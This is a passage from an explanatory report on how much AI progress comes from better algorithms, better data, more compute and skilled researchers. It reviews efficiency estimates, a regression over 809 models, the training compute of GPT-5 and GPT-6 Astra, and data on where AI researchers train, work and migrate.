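| 1 | 10^20 | 4 × 10^20 | 4× |
| 2 | 10^21 | 8 × 10^21 | 8× |
| 3 | 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 16× |
| 4 | 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 32× |

The models' efficiency gain over method A doubles every year, even though nobody has had a new idea since year 1. If developers had stayed at 10^20 FLOP, the gain would have stayed at 4×. A formula like Ho and colleagues', in which methods improve only with the date, would tend to attribute the later doublings to new discoveries.

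The choice of reference method matters just as much with real models. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, so its growth rate is zero. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore needs a stated reference method, and a high rate relative to an old method doesn't imply any improvement on the models people use now.

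Most of the yearly estimates have to ignore this problem. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that efficiency might improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but assumes the same rate at both because it had too little data to check.

### How reliable is the 3,360×?

The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip several generations old. Anson Ho objected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so applying the results to the largest models means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. The small runs might also not show whether a gain depends on scale in larger models.

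Small errors in the slopes change the estimate a great deal over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper, from 6,930× in the abstract of the conference version to 3,360× in the latest. Its rough agreement with 22,000× is therefore weak confirmation. The finding that two changes account for most of the measured gain is more reliable, since it held throughout these tests.

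The LSTM may be an unfair baseline. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper slope, which would reduce the 352× estimate.

Later work on a redesigned LSTM suggests that the Transformer wasn't the only route to these gains. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with Transformers across 672 training runs, using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute over almost all of that range. This means that the 352× measures how poorly one old design scaled, and that other replacements might have done as well as the Transformer. It doesn't show that the LSTMs of 2012 would have scaled well, because the xLSTM differs greatly from them, partly because it can process the tokens of a training text in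 parallel.

The estimate for mixture-of-experts models, however, is probably too low. The paper treats their advantage as a fixed 2× at most. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage grows with compute. Their formula predicted an advantage of over 7× at 10^22 FLOP for a well-chosen design. To check it, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, though the first used roughly a seventh of the compute. If this result holds more widely, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary Transformers keeps growing with compute, and the zero growth rate in the earlier comparison is wrong.

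The study does not cover post-training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) suggests that the gain from reinforcement learning for reasoning also depends on scale, because a model that almost never succeeds produces little for training to reinforce. But nobody has yet measured how the gain changes with compute.

### A direct test at two model sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, similarly divide innovations into compute-independent advances, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which may have no effect or even do harm until a developer has enough compute to benefit from them. Using published results, they estimated gains of 20× to 50× for the Transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts models, both of which they classed as compute-dependent. They estimated gains of about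 1.7× each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which they classed as compute-independent.

These estimates are rough. The 11× figure comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and those models differ in many other ways.

The team also trained two sizes of a GPT-2-style model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They measured how much sooner each change let the model reach a given loss. A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

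| Change | Expected type | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both of the above, plus FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

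Attention is the mechanism a Transformer uses to relate tokens to one another. Multi-query and sparse attention are versions of it that use fewer computing resources. FlashAttention makes standard attention run faster on the chip without changing the result.

Sanderson and colleagues see these results as support for their framework. As predicted, both compute-dependent changes did less harm in the larger model, though neither helped. The compute-independent changes fit their label less well. Their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which looks like scale dependence in the other direction. The experiment can't show whether the decline would continue, because it tested only two sizes and the runs stopped well before the models finished improving.

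A mild decline does not seem unusual either. Gundlach examined a public contest to train a GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, and found slightly larger gains for smaller models there too. He suspects some entries rely on tricks that work at only one model size. Since the contest began in 2024, entries have raised efficiency roughly 30-fold with model size and data held fixed. Gundlach treats that total as a stand-in for progress on GPT-2-style models from 2019 to 2026, which works out to about 1.6× a year.

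### The case that most progress is data progress

None of these experiments varies the training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the gain came from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which is much stronger than Meta's Llama 2 even though he considers their architectures and training set-ups practically identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tasks developers use to test models.

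Spending on data also supports this view. According to Millidge, the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, which as far as he could tell came mostly from large AI developers. This shows that developers value better data, but it doesn't show how much compute better data saves. He proposed settling the question by training old and new model designs on both old and new data, using the same compute.

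In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a gain of 12.0×, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7×.

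As in the removal experiments, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the individual gains. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44×, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years.

The result supports Millidge, but only for small models and simple tests. Most of the datasets were different selections from the same web crawl, so the experiment left out the synthetic and expert-written data that he considers most important. It also understates the value of some improvements to model design, because many of them make very large training runs stable or affordable, and small runs would have worked without them.

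There is good evidence that the benefit of selecting data shrinks with scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters to 670 million tokens of raw web text, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent. With little compute, models trained on the raw text did worst. But models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough passes through the data, did better when trained on the raw text than on any of the filtered versions. Large enough models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order, perhaps because related words still appeared in the same document.

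For a full web crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that raw text could become the better choice at around 10^30 FLOP. That is 100,000 times the compute of a 10^25 FLOP run, so filtering should remain worthwhile for some time. Still, Patel and Han's figure of 12× may be too high for frontier models, at least for the part of the gain that comes from filtering.

Much of the disagreement between Millidge and Gundlach et al. comes from what they measure. The 22,000× and 3,360× figures are both based on loss, not benchmark scores. Training on mathematics problems can greatly improve a model's mathematics scores while barely improving its predictions of ordinary prose, so the leftover factor of 6.5 does not measure the contribution of data. One of Gundlach's coauthors made the same point in a reply to Millidge, adding that the team was not trying to explain improvements in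 capability more broadly.

Data probably matters more for capability than the loss figures suggest. Epoch AI notes in its review that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this more easily than innovations that help only as compute grows.

### Why GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper to train

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tries to fit these pieces together in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He divides progress into five kinds:

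- **The core learning algorithm.** Apart from the Transformer itself and the corrected ratio of model size to data, he thinks improvements since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or about 30 percent a year.
- **Longer inputs.** Several techniques let models handle much longer texts. He considers them very important but could not put a number on them.
- **Optimisation for particular hardware.** This can save a lot compared with a careless first version, but a chip can't run at more than 100 percent of its capacity.
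- **Data.** This includes expert-written material, synthetic data and distillation from stronger models.
- **New abilities.** Reasoning, image input and tool use change what a model can do, so a saving in compute doesn't describe them well.

Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, checked this account against nanochat, a small open project led by Andrej Karpathy. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that the company spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat could beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, for about $73, a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years.

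Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for 6×, better learning algorithms for 5×, optimisation for 2.5× and better data for 8×. He chose these figures to multiply to 600, so they show that his account is consistent with the total but do not test it. Part of the saving comes from cheaper hardware rather than better methods, and excluding that part leaves a 100-fold fall in cost, or about 1.9× a year.

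Gundlach broke down the cost saving in an earlier replication of GPT-2, which Karpathy completed in 2024 for $672. He attributes about 10× of the saving to cheaper hardware, 3× to needing fewer operations and a little over 2× to using the chips better. The reduction in operations came largely from data, but he doubts that text quality was the main reason. OpenAI probably went through the same small dataset about ten times, while Karpathy used fresh text throughout. Gundlach concludes that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 far more efficiently with a larger dataset of the same quality. The uncertainty is large because OpenAI never published how many passes it made over its data.

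Nanochat has continued to get faster, and its public leaderboard records what changed each time. In early 2026, two rounds of changes to model size, number precision and batch size cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 3.04 hours to 2.76. In March, according to nanochat's documentation, switching to a different dataset cut it to 2.02 hours. The new dataset made training about 1.4 times as fast, compared with 1.1 times for the earlier changes together. Some of the gain from the dataset may come from text that happens to resemble the CORE tests, and if so, the gain would be smaller on other tasks.

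## Do the best models improve through more compute or better methods?

Savings like nanochat's make it cheaper to reach an old capability. They don't show how much better methods have improved the best models, because the developers of those models also used far more compute than before. Dividing the credit between methods and compute requires an assumption about what each would have achieved alone.

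### Dividing credit between inputs that grew together

Suppose a developer replaces old methods and a small training run with new methods and a large one, and its benchmark score rises from 20 to 80 percent. The other two scores in this invented example show the effect of changing only one input:

| | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| Small training run | 20% | 30% |
| Large training run | 50% | 80% |

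Adding the compute first raises the score by 30 points, and the new methods then add another 30. In the opposite order, the methods add 10 points and the compute adds 50. So compute's share of the credit is either half or five-sixths, depending on the order. A common compromise is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an input's contribution over every possible order. In this example, it assigns 40 points to compute and 20 to methods.

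The bigger problem is that developers rarely train the models behind the 30 and the 50. Outsiders see only the 20 and the 80 and have to estimate the rest with a formula fitted to other models, so the split between compute and methods depends on which formula they use. And if a method's advantage grows with compute, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found for the Transformer, part of the gain comes from having both the better method and more compute, and can't be credited to either alone.

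Using Shapley values, Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 percent of the gains in language models up to 2023 to more compute and data, and 5 to 40 percent to better algorithms. They cautioned that these contributions were hard to separate because compute and data had usually grown at the same time as algorithms improved.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made a more detailed attempt. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Developers released models of very different sizes within the same few months, which helps to separate the effect of compute from the effect of the date. The regression is:

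ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀ C + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Here y is a model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of that score, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where further changes are harder to achieve. β₀ is a constant, and the other four terms are the parts that share the credit:

- **Compute.** C is training compute, from the 6 × N × D shortcut, and β_c is the return to it.
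- **Shared progress.** δ_t measures how much better models became over time at the same compute, across all developers. It takes one value for each of three release periods.
- **Developer effects.** ν_j measures how far one developer's models beat others of the same compute and period. This is the "secret sauce" of the title, and it could include private data, fine-tuning techniques or stronger models used as teachers.
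- **Model effects.** ε is whatever remains, such as a model's specialisation or a training run that went unusually well.

The estimate of β_c is 0.789. Ten times the compute therefore raises the log-odds by 0.789, enough to lift a score from 50 to 69 percent. Dividing any other effect by β_c turns it into an equivalent multiple of compute. For shared progress, the multiple is:

M = 10^(δ_t/β_c)

For the last period, which began in July 2024, δ_t is 0.692, so M is 7.5. A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as a developer in the last period to get the same score.

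The 7.5× figure is less reliable than it looks. The same calculation gives 7.8× for the middle period, which would mean that all the shared progress came early. It gives about 2× for the 122 models from major developers, but about 51× for the larger half of those models.

Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45 percent among those from major developers. Depending on the sample, developer effects explained 14 to 34 percent, shared progress 3 to 10 percent and model effects 32 to 47 percent. These shares describe why models differ. To find out why the best models improved, Mertens and colleagues compared the top scorer of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top scorer of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compared the smallest models from major developers that reached a modest score of 15 percent, starting with Google's Flan-UL2 and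 ending with Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best models: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest models above 15%: Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effects | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effects | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, before rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Between the two best models, compute grew by a factor of about 5,000, which alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. The negative model effect means GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute, developer and release date would predict. The paper's headline figure, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, comes from a slightly different calculation, in which compute accounts for 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. These shares depend on where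 zero is set, and the logarithm of compute has no natural zero, so the change between the two models is easier to interpret.

The compute needed to reach the modest score fell about 50-fold, with shared progress and developer effects contributing roughly equally. The fall is close to 8,000-fold when the comparison includes small developers.

### How far the frontier result depends on estimated compute

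OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.AI. This estimate is probably several times too high. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. The blogger tmychow assumes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that GPT-4.5 took ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, which would be about 2 × 10^26.

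The return to compute, β_c, is another weak point. It is 0.467 instead of 0.789 among the larger models from major developers, and the smaller value is probably more relevant at the frontier. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the regression unchanged.

| Assumption | Growth in compute | Compute's share of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 5,000× | 115% |
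| GPT-4.5 used as much as Grok 4 | 630× | 87% |
| GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4 | 260× | 75% |
| Published compute, return for larger models | 5,000× | 68% |

Compute still accounts for most of the gain in every row. Combining the changes would lower compute's share further, but multiplying their separate effects would not give the right figure, because correcting the compute estimates would also change the estimated return to compute.

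Mertens and colleagues tried to address this concern by repeating the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect.AI. DeepSeek-V3 is then the best model, and compute is still the main source of improvement. But they list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the shortcut gives if you count all 671 billion of its parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model with only 37 billion parameters active for each token, so the right figure is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 18 times lower. With the published return to compute, this correction cuts compute's share of the gain over Llama 2 70B from about four-fifths to about a quarter, which means better methods account for most of that gain.

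The sample is also limited because it relies mainly on one benchmark, although the pattern was similar on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, where compute's share of the best model's score went from 75 to 73 percent and shared progress was worth 11×. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 809 separate training runs. When a model had no token count of its own, Mertens and colleagues used its base model's count.

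Developer effects remove some of the selection bias that Whitfill described. A developer that is always efficient and always uses a lot of compute no longer makes compute look more useful than it is. Bias remains if a developer saves its best methods for its largest runs or scales up most when its methods are falling behind.

### Which developers are more efficient?

Mertens and colleagues compare each developer's compute efficiency with that of a group of small developers. They estimate that Microsoft and Nvidia are about 60 times as efficient as that group, while DeepSeek is only 2.3 times as efficient. DeepSeek's figure is probably too low because the compute for DeepSeek-V3 is overstated.

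The evidence of a secret sauce is weaker for the frontier companies. The regression coefficients imply about 13× for xAI, 10× for OpenAI and 9× for Anthropic, but the errors are so large that none of the three is clearly different from the small developers or from the other two.

Some of the large factors may reflect distillation from bigger models, because the shortcut leaves out the teacher's compute. Synthetic data can have a similar effect, and Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as a good example of what it can achieve. This also matters for the 50-fold saving, since developer effects explain about half of it.

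Models from the same developer also differ greatly in efficiency. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th, after accounting for developer and release period. On MATH Level 5 the gap was 186-fold, perhaps because some models were trained on far more mathematics than others. Even a developer with good methods can't be sure how well a particular run will turn out.

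### GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, from the regression because the data don't include the compute these models use while answering. With them included, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, so what happened afterwards is the more important test.

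OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was probably the first GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a much better use of money. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling post-training adds $4 million to the bill, while tripling pre-training adds $400 million. Alternatively, the developer could cut pre-training to about $20 million and get the same performance. These figures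 are illustrative, and the saving depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, and was under competitive pressure not to wait. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

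Despite GPT-4.5's reception, more pre-training still brought the expected gains, but other ways of improving a model had become much cheaper. tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain over GPT-4 from its extra pre-training. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded that prediction.

GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, which would be more than 50-fold over the same period, but they often didn't produce the best models. If the best models had depended on training compute as heavily as Mertens and colleagues' headline suggests, progress should have slowed.

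### Reasoning models improved faster

On most measures, progress sped up instead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks), METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML (a set of machine-learning tasks). For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well they predicted later ones.

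Three of the four showed clear acceleration. The best fit on those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. For time horizons, the lines were fitted to the logarithms. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Reasoning models therefore brought more than the single jump that Epoch AI had estimated in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models' scores on the Capabilities Index rose by roughly 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration began some months before o1 was released, so reasoning may not fully explain it.

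WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused recent reinforcement learning on these conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in trend is harder to detect. The three measures on which progress did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up as much.

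### Better methods, or compute spent elsewhere?

Both explanations are partly right. If OpenAI had simply moved compute from pre-training to post-training, GPT-5's final training run would have used as much compute as GPT-4.5's. It probably used less, so better methods improved the best models without a larger run. A regression on training compute would attribute the whole improvement to methods.

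But these studies count only the compute used in the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It puts the training cost of GPT-4.5 somewhat below Grok 4's $500 million, so GPT-4.5's final run probably accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. GPT-5 needed a smaller final run partly because OpenAI had spent more on working out how to train it.

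Some of the compute also moved from training to answering questions. Users pay for longer reasoning with every question, and the training figure leaves that compute out. A larger model may also have generated training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's training compute should then count towards the smaller one's total, and there is no agreed answer.

Post-training could deliver gains with little extra compute only for a short time. By one estimate in Epoch AI's analysis, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would double total training compute, and tripling it again would nearly triple the total. Further gains would again need much larger training runs, unless someone found another neglected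 stage of training to improve.

Better accounting of research spending could settle more of this question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists how developers divide that spending among staff, data, experiments and running models as one of the biggest unknowns in the field. Total spending on compute is easier to track. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending grew about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's grew about threefold a year. But these totals can't show how much of a new model's ability came from its training, from earlier experiments or from longer reasoning.

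### GPT-6 and the return of larger training runs

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run took 90 to 120 days and estimates its cost at $500 million to $1 billion from hourly chip rates. OpenAI's flagship models therefore seem to have improved on smaller training runs for only a short period.

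OpenAI changed both compute and methods for GPT-6 Astra, so the model doesn't show that compute matters more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pre-training and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index at release with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, the four-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol equals about three months of progress. On software engineering, Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167, despite being OpenAI's largest run.

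## How much do skilled researchers matter?

Researchers contribute to every gain in efficiency, but their share of the credit is hard to measure because skill has no unit like the FLOP. The evidence consists of what researchers say holds them back, how many there are, where they work, what employers pay them and what happens when they change jobs.

### What AI researchers said in 2022

*The Main Resource is the Human* is a 2023 survey of AI researchers in the US by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET sent most of the questionnaires in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answers predate large changes in the field.

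In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) report collecting email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people in AI jobs in industry. Only 410 people completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it, together under 2 percent of those on the lists. Two-thirds of those who finished worked at universities and 29 percent in industry.

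The questions covered each respondent's most significant project of the past five years, what they would spend money on first if their current project's budget doubled, and what drives progress in AI as a whole.

| Question | People | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First spending priority if the budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
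| Strongly agree that more of it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongly agree that more of it will drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

Respondents ranked people as most important to their own projects but compute as most important to the field's past progress. These answers are compatible because the first row is about skill, while the last two are about the number of researchers. Someone can consider skill essential without thinking that a larger field would move much faster. For the next decade, 53 percent chose better algorithms, the most popular answer.

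The 90 percent figure is weak evidence because respondents rated each factor separately, and few experts would call their own expertise unimportant. The budget question is more informative because it made them choose. Respondents also said they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had never rejected one for lack of compute.

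But the respondents who used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough, and they resemble the staff of today's leading developers more than the typical respondent does. Gelles and colleagues accepted that a lack of compute was holding back progress on general-purpose models, but thought this affected only a small minority of researchers. Musser, the lead author of the 2023 report, called large language models "important but anomalous" within AI. That described the whole field fairly, but those models now set the frontier.

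CSET's *How Important is Compute to the Future of AI*, from May 2023, also argued that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing, but the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year.

### How many researchers are there?

Estimates of the number of AI researchers range from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand, depending on who counts as one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the US, including anyone with visible output such as papers, datasets or models. The data company Digital Science counts 14,000 active AI researchers in the US and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article.

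Very few people can build a frontier model. The Korean newspaper report *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타* quotes a recruiter who thinks 1,000 people worldwide, or 2,000 at most, can develop and deploy a large foundation model. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, published by 智能涌现, reports a Chinese headhunter's estimate that about 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training run. Both figures are guesses by recruiters, who earn money from the shortage.

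Total employee counts for companies are more reliable but include lawyers and sales staff. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That is growth of about 2.7 times a year, compared with roughly four times a year for its spending on compute.

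In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart found 356 authors across DeepSeek's seven main papers, but only 31 had worked on all seven. DeepSeek's research team is therefore about 11 times larger if one counts every author rather than only those 31.

### Where they train and work

The longest-running data on this come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), traces the careers of 10,280 of the 25,677 people with papers at the 2025 conference. It treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. 세계일보's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상* gives some of the more detailed figures.

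| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the US | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Took their first degree in the US | 20% | 13% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, work in the US | 32% | 21% |

A change in method could explain some of this shift. The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, while the 2025 sample consists of authors whose full education Ma and Yang could trace.

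Ma and Yang describe the US as a magnet for Chinese talent, partly because the share of Chinese graduates among US-based authors rose by 4 percentage points. That share seems to have risen because Chinese graduates working in the US declined more slowly, as a proportion of all authors, than everyone else working there. In the table, the Chinese graduates fell from about 15 percent of all authors to 12 percent, while the others fell from about 31 percent to 22 percent.

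A bigger problem is that most conference authors don't build the best models. The ten institutions with the most NeurIPS authors in 2025 were nine universities and Google, whereas three companies made the top ten in 2022. Yet Stanford HAI attributes 87 of 2025's 95 notable models to industry and only one to academia. Companies may have dropped down the ranking because they publish less, not because they employ fewer good researchers.

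The few figures on frontier teams also differ from those on researchers more broadly. About 36 percent of US-based NeurIPS authors took their first degree in China, but only 15 percent of GPT-5's contributors have any degree from a Chinese university, according to an Economist analysis cited by 凤凰网. At DeepSeek, 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The Hoover Institution study treats this as evidence that China can produce frontier researchers without American training. It also found that the 80 authors who had held a US affiliation were the most cited group, and that most of them now work in China.

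### Migration and visas

Most leading Chinese AI researchers who had already settled in the US have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked there in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to China and three had gone elsewhere. These figures count every researcher equally, though one of the ten who moved to China, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

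The net inflow of AI authors and inventors to the US, measured as a 12-month rolling average, fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The data leave out talent in China, so they may miss much of the movement between China and the US. Ma and Yang's net gain of 2,145 researchers for the US doesn't contradict this decline, because it compares where people took their first degree with where they work now, regardless of when they moved.

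Ma and Yang think more Chinese graduates stay in China because its AI industry offers more jobs and US visas have become harder to get. An order from Donald Trump's first term bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the US. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) explains that the US restrictions apply to people with ties to institutions involved in China's effort to merge military and civilian technology. China also has new rules that let officials stop citizens from leaving for months or years if those citizens break export controls in ways that threaten the country's industrial or technological security.

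These figures show where researchers are. To estimate what they add, one has to look at how they could improve a model.

### Finding ideas

Some ideas from small teams have spread to nearly every developer. One example is ResNet, by Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds a correction to the signal it receives instead of replacing it, which makes it possible to train much deeper networks. 凤凰网 reports that the ResNet paper is the most cited of this century by *Nature*'s count and that its central idea is in almost all generative models.

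It is much harder to say what would have happened without He's team. Another group might have found the same idea a year later, or a different one that worked as well. The redesigned LSTM, for example, turned out to be a plausible rival to the Transformer. Looking only at famous papers also leaves out the talented people whose ideas failed. Because Microsoft's researchers published their work, rivals benefited as much as Microsoft did. A country or company can therefore gain from the ideas of researchers it doesn't employ, as long as they publish.

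### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers also decide how to use a developer's compute, most of which goes on things other than the final training run. Suppose one in ten experiments produces something useful, and a better team raises that to 11 in 100. The developer gets as many useful results as it would from 10 percent more experiments. (These numbers are invented.)

Most of the evidence that skilled people make such a difference is testimony. 智能涌现 reports that one complete experiment on a large model can use tens of millions of yuan of compute, so a poorly chosen experiment can cost more than several researchers earn in a year. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in 2025 that frontier research needs the smallest group of people who can keep the whole system in their heads.

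The statistical evidence is indirect. Mertens and colleagues found differences in efficiency between developers. Better judgement about experiments could explain some of these differences, but so could better data, distillation or luck.

### Carrying know-how between firms

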